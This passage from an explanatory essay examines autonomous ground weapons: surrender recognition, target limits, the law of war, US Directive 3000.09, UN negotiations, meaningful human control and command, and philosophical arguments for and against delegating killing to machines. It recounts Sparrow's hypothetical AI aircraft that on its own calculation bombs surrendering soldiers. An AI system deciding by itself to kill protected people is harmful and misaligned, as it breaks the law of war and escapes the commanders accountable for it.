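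The torpedo comparison works less well for a robot attacking a trench. Soldiers often surrender because the attackers have reached them, so a check made when the robot set off, twelve minutes earlier, would miss many surrenders.

Limits on targets can avoid this problem, but each one makes the robot less useful:

| Limit | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Small area | Encounters with distant civilians | The enemy can escape by leaving the area |
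| Short time | Attacks after the situation has changed | The robot can't guard a road for days |
| Only uncrewed machines | Killing people | It can't fight infantry, and a robotic tank may look like a crewed one |
| Only units that are firing | Attacks on people who have surrendered | The enemy can stop firing whenever a robot is near |

The last limit is less serious than it seems. Sparrow points out that a weapon whose presence keeps the enemy from firing is still valuable, for example while infantry cross open ground. But it couldn't attack troops moving into position who hadn't fired yet.

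He also considers electronic beacons that soldiers could switch on to surrender. These might work for tanks and aircraft, but he doubts that every infantryman would carry one, let alone every militia member. If robots ignored all other signals, a soldier who had lost his beacon would have no way to surrender.

Sparrow thinks the most promising limit is to use such weapons only in kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to recognise or hardly arises, such as combat between submarines or armoured vehicles. An army could then use them against tanks in open country, but not to clear a trench. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a campaign group he helped to found, goes much further, proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons with only narrow exceptions. Even an exempted weapon would have to wait for a human decision for as long as safety allowed, and it could never attack people autonomously.

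## What do law and military policy count as human control?

Neither the law of war nor American military policy requires a person to approve each shot. Both call for people to make careful decisions about an attack, but neither limits how long before the shot those decisions can be made. A fully autonomous ground robot is therefore legal in principle, though an army would struggle to use one lawfully in a trench where soldiers may be surrendering. UN talks on a stricter rule have gone on for over a decade, and in November 2026 countries extended them by two years.

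### The law of war

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic rules as custom that binds every country:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
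- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on people. The Protocol addresses most of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include a commander and his staff as well as the soldier who fires. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual likewise treats the rules as binding on whoever uses an autonomous weapon, and does not require the weapon to make legal judgements.

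The Protocol doesn't mention approval of each shot because it regulates attacks, and one attack can include thousands of shots. An artillery commander can order a whole barrage without anyone approving each shell. The drafters also had little reason to require a human decision in the 1970s, when people aimed and fired almost every weapon except mines.

How often a person must make the legal checks therefore depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole assault on a trench is one attack, the commander could make the checks before the robots set off, but if every new person a robot fires at is a separate attack, somebody has to make a judgement each time. The treaty doesn't settle this. The broader reading is more plausible when the targets are close together, known in advance and unlikely to change.

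A commander must call off an unlawful attack, so early checks are less adequate when he can't see or reach his robots to stop them. He can't recall an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or two, while a robot may search for targets for hours.

Proportionality is hard to leave to software because it requires weighing civilian lives against a military gain that depends on the rest of the battle. A commander can do some of this weighing beforehand, for example by forbidding robots to fire within 200 metres of an inhabited house. That would probably be enough when attacking a trench in empty fields, but not when fighting in a town.

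### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually.

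The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon treat a gun that shoots down mortar shells differently from a robot that clears trenches. It also sets no minimum level of human control, so in practice protection comes mostly from testing and review. A panel of senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

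Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by firing at objects, such as incoming rockets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

"Supervised" means that an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is a weaker requirement than being able to stop each shot. A tank crew, for example, can switch off a malfunctioning Trophy system but is too slow to stop an individual interception.

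The Directive also requires an autonomous weapon to stay within the area, time and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator before continuing. Robots that choose their own targets in a trench would need the full review, but the Directive doesn't ban them.

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over a stricter limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon said a supplier should not set military policy and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

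OpenAI accepted the "lawful" standard. Its published contract language bars the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But neither the law of war nor the Directive requires a person to approve each attack, so this clause restricts much less than it seems to. OpenAI also pointed out that its models would run only in the cloud, which is a more concrete obstacle to using them in a robot that has lost its communications link.

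### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. Like the American phrase, this can include choices people make long before an attack, and "involvement" is weaker than "control".

China has supported a ban since 2018 on only a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. A robot with a working off switch doesn't fit this description, so China could support the ban and still build most of the robots that worry other countries. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the criteria behind China's 2018 position "technologically and logically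 implausible".

Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each country should choose its own form of human control. Ukraine's position is less settled. Mykhailo Fedorov, who later became defence minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. NC13's commander insists on a human decision before each attack, but he doesn't set policy for the rest of the army.

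### The UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This left open whether the result would be a treaty.

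The experts' report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery.

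The new wording only requires the components to operate together. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change from one target to the next, so nobody can say in advance which parts make up the weapon. A country might even have to give a sensor the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons.

The description also uses the word "capable", which, read literally, refers to what a machine could do rather than how soldiers use it. The C-RAM gun might therefore count as an autonomous weapon if its fire killed someone, even though a person must authorise each engagement.

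The experts agreed, in a non-binding text, that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But the United States and Russia weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version drops ethical considerations, any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and the reference to the design and development of weapons. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

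The Convention's review conference then met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026)). Russia also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings by objecting to the rules of procedure.

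On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts can recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This goes further than discussing elements, but any country that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

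The General Assembly can't be blocked in this way, because it votes by majority, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In 2025 it voted 164 to 6 to call on the Convention's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Seven states abstained, including China. Britain and Ukraine neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

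The American vote was a change, because the United States neither opposed nor abstained on the first such resolution in committee in 2023, when Russia complained that the text undermined the expert group (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). In October 2026, 163 states voted in committee for a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument. That count makes a treaty seem closer than it is, because voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to very little. By September only 76 states had expressed support for moving to negotiations on binding rules.

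Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the Convention, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, so countries that join may still leave if they feel threatened.

### Meaningful human control

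Many supporters of a treaty want it to require meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report, and it soon became central to the UN talks. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that the term still has no agreed definition and is not part of the law of war. The expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

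The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more precise meaning in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they own as theirs. This led to two conditions for control over a machine:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
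- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

If a soldier has good reason not to shoot a man who is surrendering, a robot satisfies tracking only if its behaviour changes when the man surrenders. Human approval alone doesn't satisfy tracking. A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man fails it, because his approval doesn't depend on whether the man is a fighter. An operator who has no idea how often the software is wrong can't satisfy tracing.

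A weapon can also satisfy both conditions without anyone approving its shots. Trophy fires because a grenade is about to hit the tank, which is why the crew want it to fire. If the commander understands the danger to nearby infantry and keeps them clear, the crew arguably have meaningful control.

Military and legal writers often use a test that is more practical and easier to check than tracking and tracing. Hepworth and colleagues cite four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control: trained operators with clear information, an effective way to intervene in time, predictable and well-tested equipment, and a system of accountability. But if intervening "in time" means before each shot, this test rules out Trophy, which few people want to ban.

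### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that building autonomous machines makes little sense if humans then supervise them so closely that the machines lose their advantages. Supervision also slows decisions and is impossible when the enemy jams the communications link.

Their model is mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, then lets them work out how. A robot would receive the commander's intent, limits and instructions on when to report back. Accountability would rest on the whole unit's training, testing and procedures rather than on one person's ability to stop the machine. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, had a more cautious version, inspired by advance care directives in medicine, in which well-bounded instructions set out what the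 machine may do in particular situations.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional UGV carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The robot's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards.

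This is sensible for an evacuation, because waiting by the tree could kill the patient. It would be much worse for an attack, because the robot could kill someone outside its limits and get approval only afterwards. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits to stop or get operator input before continuing. Hepworth and colleagues don't work through a case in which the robot attacks anyone.

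The comparison with human subordinates is also weak in places. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. They rate shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. A lieutenant who goes beyond his orders can use what he knows about the war, the law and his commander to judge whether the commander would agree, but a robot has to get that knowledge from its training and instructions.

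### Which versions of the trench attack pass?

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) also counts setting limits in advance as a kind of human involvement, but only if people can observe how the system behaves and revise those limits. The commander of robots that choose their own targets only sets limits. If he can't change the stored target types after a bad attack, they are part of the system's design and don't count as human involvement.

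The table also includes the Red Cross's proposed treaty, which would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest.

| Standard | Infantry platoon | Remotely controlled robots | Robots that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Can pass | Can pass | Legal in principle, but probably fails in a trench |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not relevant | Passes without senior review | Needs senior review or a waiver |
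| Meaningful human control | Passes | Passes if the operator can see well enough | Probably fails tracking |
| Meaningful human command | Passes | Passes | Could pass after enough testing |
| Red Cross proposal | Not relevant | Passes | Fails |

The platoon passes the tracking test because its soldiers can respond to what they see, though they can still break the law. The remotely controlled robots pass for the same reason, as long as their operators have a clear picture. If smoke hides the man at the corner and the operator fires anyway, a human is in the loop but has little control in the tracking sense.

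The robots that choose their own targets may well satisfy tracing, if a trained commander knows their error rates and chooses to send them. Tracking is harder to satisfy, because software that can't reliably recognise a surrender won't respond to one of the most important reasons not to shoot. The same weakness makes the attack legally doubtful, since the commander would be sending a weapon he expects will attack people the law protects.

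These verdicts depend on the target as much as on the robot. Suppose the army sends the same robots against tanks in open country, within a small area and for 20 minutes. The commander's checks are still recent when the robots fire, so the attack could plausibly satisfy the law of war and both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

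## Is it wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine?

Leaving the decision to kill to a machine is probably not always wrong, but it is usually wrong if it puts civilians in more danger than human soldiers would. Most arguments that it is wrong in every case also apply to artillery, or to people who approve a computer's targets without much thought. The arguments in favour depend on evidence about machines in combat that nobody seems to have published.

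### Who answers for the killing?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when a machine does it. His argument is roughly this:

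1. An army may only use weapons that normally leave somebody who can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.
2. The designers can't fairly answer for a machine that learns to behave in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for a choice the machine made.
4. The machine can't answer for anything, because nobody can punish it.
5. An army therefore may not use such machines to kill.

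Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army that can't name anyone responsible for a killing treats its enemies like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. For the fourth premise, he argues that punishment only works on something that can suffer in a way other people take seriously. A robot that could suffer like that would matter as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this premise, but even if it someday made sense to punish a very sophisticated robot, that wouldn't help with today's ground robots.

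The third premise is the weak one. Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, somebody who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. A commander who sends out a robot that can almost tell a soldier from a civilian seems to be in the same position.

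Simpson and Müller then divide up responsibility as engineers do for a bridge. A public authority decides how reliable the robot must be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was built for. If the robot kills a civilian because one of them failed, whoever failed is to blame. But nobody will be to blame for some deaths, just as nobody is to blame when a well-built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. Simpson and Müller think these deaths can be permissible if the standard is high enough, though somebody may still owe the families compensation.

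They set two conditions for that standard. The robots must put civilians at less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. It doesn't matter that the civilians never agreed to the robots. Villagers below a new dam face the new danger that it will burst, but they are still better off if the dam prevents more drownings than it is likely to cause.

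Another reply is that it is enough for someone to be responsible for the risk. A man who drops a brick from a motorway bridge doesn't control which car it hits, but he is plainly responsible for taking the chance. Likewise, a commander decides whether to send out a robot that has a known chance of attacking the wrong people. He may have to explain and apologise for a death without deserving blame for it, if the risk was reasonable and he knew enough about it. This might not satisfy a family who want to know who killed their son, but an artillery officer whose shell went astray can't tell them much more.

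Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This is fairer than choosing somebody to blame afterwards, which is how operators become moral crumple zones. It's still unclear what accepting responsibility for ten thousand robots would mean for a defence minister, beyond resigning when something goes badly wrong.

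*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, argued that machines could make it easier to hold commanders to account. Human decisions under fire are opaque too, and software can record the information it used and the options it rejected. This would help investigators if the records survive and the army hands them over. According to the paper, the real ethical problem is that machines may be too unpredictable, because a commander can only answer for a risk if he has some idea how big it is.

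Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can fully predict it, it resembles long-range artillery and the commander can answer for it. His argument is about machines that really choose their own targets, and in 2007 he thought no existing weapon did so in the sense he meant. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them.

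The argument also applies to some centaur forces. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an icon because an AI system has labelled it hostile. The pilot decides to fire, but he relies on the system's earlier decision, which he can't check. An officer who approves Maven's suggestions is in much the same position, but a Ukrainian operator who finds the target through his own camera is not.

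### Dignity

Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called in a 2013 report for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. A year earlier the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to machines. Both were concerned with human dignity as well as accuracy. One version of the argument is:

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless somebody has recognised him as a person and considered whether to spare him.
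2. A machine can't do this, because it only matches sensor data to a type of target.
3. It is therefore wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it chooses a lawful target.

Heyns later wrote that a machine's targets have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Renic and Schwarz quote this line with approval in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023).

But soldiers under an artillery barrage can't appeal to anyone either. The gunners are many kilometres away and know nothing about the individual men in the trench. A mine is worse, since nobody knows who will step on it. Sparrow accepts the point about mines, and thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Artillery is the harder case for defenders of the dignity argument, because few of them want to ban it.

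Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* tried to distinguish autonomous weapons from accepted ones by arguing that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy, or even convey disrespect. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called that distinction "illusory". Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespect is partly a matter of convention. They expect people to get used to robots in war, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. This is not very reassuring, because people have also got used to many things that were wrong. But it does suggest that disgust at the idea of a killer robot is, on its own, weak evidence that using one is wrong.

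Renic and Schwarz offer a better way to distinguish a robot from a shell. They point out that the wounds may be identical, and argue that the problem is how the target was chosen. They say software can't recognise everything that determines whether a person is a legitimate target, particularly in a city or against fighters without uniforms. This argument is partly about accuracy, so better software would weaken it, but they would still object that a machine has no conception of a person.

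Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, rely on an implicit contract between soldiers instead. On their view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. A gunner who fires a shell is using a permission the enemy gave him, which he can't pass on to a robot. This explains why a shell might be acceptable and a robot not, but the contract is imaginary, and a conscript forced into the army has hardly agreed to anything. If soldiers could negotiate a real contract, they might prefer a robot that spared the wounded to a human enemy who often didn't.

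Among centaur forces, remote control passes this test fairly well. The Russian soldiers who surrendered to a robot in the Kharkiv region could appeal to the person watching through its camera. A man whose name is on a list that a reviewer approves in 20 seconds has hardly any more chance to appeal than he would with a fully autonomous weapon. If dignity requires somebody to consider the individual, a quick approval doesn't meet that requirement.

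### Killing for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) gives two objections. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. This objection is weaker against software that learns from examples, because nobody has to write down the rules, but that kind of learning may not amount to judgement either.

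The second objection would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake:

1. Killing somebody is morally worse if the killer doesn't act for the right reasons, even if the victim is a legitimate target.
2. A machine can't act for moral reasons.
3. Killing by machine is therefore always worse in one respect than killing by a soldier who acts for the right reasons.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because the enemy belongs to an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only enemy soldiers. Most people would still feel uneasy about sending him. A robot doesn't hate anyone, so it is more like a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills.

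One reply is that the reasons that matter belong to whoever sends the robot, just as nobody asks whether a bullet had the right motive. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons don't decide anything and merely carry out targeting rules that people have programmed into them. Renic and Schwarz answer that engineers train such systems rather than simply programming them, so nobody wrote the rule that selected a particular man. They responded to Heller at greater length in a symposium prompted by his article (Schwarz and Renic (2025), *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*).

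They are right about how the software works, but this doesn't show that the commander's reasons are irrelevant. If he sends robots to stop an invasion, and has good grounds to think they will attack only the invaders, his reasons seem as good as those of an officer who sends infantry.

The objection is also easy to outweigh. If the racist is the only soldier who can reach a village in time to save it, the army should send him. If robots killed fewer civilians, it would likewise be strange to accept more civilian deaths just so that the killers had better motives. Human soldiers also often shoot out of fear or revenge, or because everyone else is shooting. The objection therefore favours only soldiers who act for good reasons, whether they carry a rifle or steer a robot. It applies to a centaur force when the operator simply follows the machine's recommendations.

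### Cold killing

Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage. Their worry is about killing that is calm and organised, which has often been worse:

1. When an organisation sorts people into categories and kills them by procedure, its members tend to lose sight of the victims as individuals and stop restraining themselves.
2. Autonomous weapons always kill in this way.
3. They are therefore likely to weaken restraint in war.

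In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Kelman described how this happens. Authorisation lets people feel that somebody else has settled the moral question. Routine gives them fewer occasions to think about it. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem not to matter. Renic and Schwarz find these processes in the British sweeps of the Boer War, in the Nazi camps and in the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead and soldiers counted almost anyone as an enemy. They also cite Barack Obama, who said the machinery of the American drone programme "started becoming too easy". They stress that they don't consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide.

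*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) adds to this argument the idea of "moral deskilling", that people who rarely make moral decisions get worse at making them, as with any other skill. If so, after an army had relied on machines for ten years, its officers might be poor judges of when to overrule them.

The history is real, but it is not very good evidence about robots. In all of these cases people did the killing, and they could have done it with rifles or machetes. The examples also include only systems that went wrong. The laws of war are a system of fixed categories too, and, as Renic and Schwarz acknowledge, they are valuable partly because they don't depend on a soldier's mood.

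In 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and got those villagers out. The massacre supports both sides of the argument. No robot would have done what Thompson did unless somebody had designed it to, but robots with decent software might not have fired on unarmed women and children in the first place, unless somebody had set them to. A lot therefore depends on who gives the orders. Robots would serve a government that wants to commit atrocities better than human soldiers would, because no robot would refuse.

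Of the four objections, this one applies most clearly to centaur forces. Drone crews fired their missiles themselves, and Renic and Schwarz also include operators who are on the loop. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour is arguably part of a more systematic form of killing than a single autonomous robot guarding a road. If Renic and Schwarz are right, an army can't solve the problem just by adding a person to approve targets.

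### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could behave better than soldiers:

1. Soldiers kill people they shouldn't partly because they are frightened, angry or bent on revenge.
2. A robot has no such emotions, and can hold its fire because it doesn't need to protect its own life.
3. Robots could therefore obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and if they did, armies would have good reason to use them.

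Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) responds to people who say a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. It quotes Scharre's summary of the idea that robots "could be programmed to never break the laws of war". Article 36 wants to prohibit weapons that target people directly, but would treat weapons that target vehicles differently.

The first premise is true. In a 2006 US Army survey that Arkin often cites, about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to hitting a civilian or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. But emotion is only one cause of civilian deaths. According to a study that Renic and Schwarz cite, close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentified targets. Some of those soldiers may have made the mistake because they were afraid, and a robot might do better there. Others had a bad view, and staying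 calm doesn't help with that. A robot also lacks the pity that sometimes stops a soldier from firing when he legally could.

Remote control already provides part of the benefit, because the operator isn't in danger and can take his time. He can still be angry, for instance if the same enemy unit killed his friends. A fair test of Arkin's claim would therefore compare autonomous robots with both remotely controlled robots and infantry.

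Showing that robots were better would take a lot of evidence. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack somebody in one encounter out of 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot does so less often, an army would need to observe about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful attack, or about 4,700 with one. The encounters would have to be realistic, in places where the software hadn't trained and with an enemy trying to deceive it. They would also have to include enough surrenders and wounded men, because a robot could do well overall by meeting mostly soldiers who were shooting at it. And 3,000 encounters in one village would prove much less than 100 in each of 30 villages, since all the robots might share a fault that only shows up elsewhere.

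Nobody seems to have published anything close to this. In 2015 Simpson and Müller thought robots could feasibly patrol the border of eastern Ukraine within a decade and attack only armour and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Those were sensible targets to start with, because civilians rarely operate them.

Arkin's argument is best understood as conditional on robots passing such a test. If they pass, the case for using them becomes strong, provided the army keeps the settings it tested, even after losing robots.

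### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted aircraft in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article. His argument also covers ground robots:

1. A commander may not expose soldiers to deadly risk unless this helps to achieve a justified goal in a way that safer means can't.
2. An uncrewed weapon can sometimes do the job just as well, and just as justly, without exposing them.
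3. In those cases the army has a duty to use it.

This is hard to dispute. If a robot can carry a bomb out of a station, it would be wrong to order a person to do it. But the argument only supports getting people out of danger, and an army can fulfil that duty through remote control, with people still making the decision to kill. Strawser can therefore consistently hold this view and be one of the three philosophers behind the right-reasons objection to autonomous weapons.

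Remote control doesn't always satisfy it, though. It fails when the enemy cuts the link, it is too slow against a rocket-propelled grenade, and the operators may be close enough to the fighting to be in danger themselves. In these cases full autonomy might save soldiers whom remote control couldn't. Ukraine's supply robots rarely need full autonomy, because the operator is already in a shelter and a broken link usually means losing the robot at worst.

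*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that remote control still exposes soldiers to harm. A drone pilot in Nevada is physically safe but may suffer psychologically, and young people currently carry much of the moral burden of their country's wars. Autonomous weapons would spread responsibility among operators, contractors and others. Even if this protected people from moral injury, it is a rather odd moral argument, because spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it is very close to what Sparrow, and Renic and Schwarz, worry about. An army should stop killings that are wrong, and people have less guilt to be spared when a killing is justified.

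### Thirty soldiers and one civilian

Suppose a company is defending a village, and the enemy sends a wave of explosive robots and small drones along a road that civilians also use. The company can require a person to approve each shot, or it can let its guns fire by themselves. The numbers are invented:

| Defence | Soldiers expected to die | Civilians expected to die |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | 30 | 1 |
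| Fully autonomous | 0 | 2 |

The autonomous defence saves thirty soldiers and kills one more civilian. The arguments give different answers:

| Argument | Is the autonomous defence permissible? |
|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Probably, because the commander knows the risk and can answer for it |
| Fair distribution of risk (Simpson and Müller) | No, because it puts civilians in more danger |
| Dignity | Yes if the guns pick out only machines, no if they pick out people |
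| Right reasons | Probably, because thirty lives outweigh the objection |
| Systematic killing | Perhaps once, but it is dangerous as a routine |
| Obeying the law better (Arkin) | The argument gives no support, because this machine is worse at sparing civilians |
| Fewest deaths | Yes, two deaths are better than 31 |
| Sparing one's own soldiers (Strawser) | Only if killing the extra civilian is not unjust |

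Simpson and Müller also attribute the "fewest deaths" view to Arkin, so he could belong to either side. Strawser's duty covers only needless risks, and a risk that soldiers take to protect a civilian isn't needless.

The main disagreement is over whether to minimize deaths or distribute risk fairly. Simpson and Müller illustrate it with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by making one million people five times as likely to die as before. Many people think the second policy is wrong because it sacrifices some people's safety for the benefit of others.

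The autonomous defence does something similar. If 10,000 civilians live in the area and share the risk equally, each one's chance of dying rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, while the soldiers get all of the benefit. Soldiers accept danger as part of their job, at least if they volunteered, and protecting civilians is a large part of why armies exist.

That is a good reason to give civilians priority, but the priority can't be absolute. Simpson and Müller's first condition would rule out the autonomous defence even if it saved 3,000 soldiers, which is very hard to accept, especially if they were conscripts. Some writers on military ethics take the opposite view, that an army may protect its own soldiers at the expense of civilians on the other side. This seems worse, since a civilian's life would then count for less because of where she lives. Thirty to one is somewhere in the middle,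 and reasonable people will disagree about it.

Different details could also reverse the verdict. Suppose losing 30 soldiers creates a 10 per cent chance that the village falls, and that the enemy would kill 20 civilians if it did. This adds two expected civilian deaths to the human-approved defence, raising the total from one to three. The autonomous defence is now safer for civilians as well as soldiers, so it meets the first condition.

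But the estimate of two civilian deaths may be badly wrong. When researchers tested the radar-recognition network in places where it hadn't trained, its error rate rose about 24-fold. If the guns' mistakes caused both of the expected civilian deaths, a 16-fold rise in those mistakes would kill 32 civilians, more than the 31 people who would die under the slower defence. A commander who trusts the estimate because it looks precise is making the mistake that Renic and Schwarz warn about. He may also find the next decision easier, and accept one more civilian death to save ten soldiers, and later to save only three.

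A real company would usually have other options. It could close the road for an hour, put sensors further out to gain time, or let the guns fire by themselves only in the sector where no civilians live. Simpson and Müller's second condition, that the risk to civilians must be as low as the technology allows, would require the commander to try these before choosing between thirty soldiers and one civilian.

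## What does winning with machines do to the people who win?

Soldiers who fight through machines are less likely to die, but some still suffer lasting psychological harm. Recent estimates suggest that about one in twenty American drone pilots has post-traumatic stress disorder, although they work far from any danger. There is less evidence of harm to armies and societies, and claims about it rest mostly on philosophical argument or on experiments with hypothetical wars.

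| Claimed effect | Measured or argued? |
|---|---|
| Remote operators develop post-traumatic stress | Measured in drone crews, but apparently not in operators of ground robots |
| Soldiers feel guilty about what an autonomous machine did | Argued |
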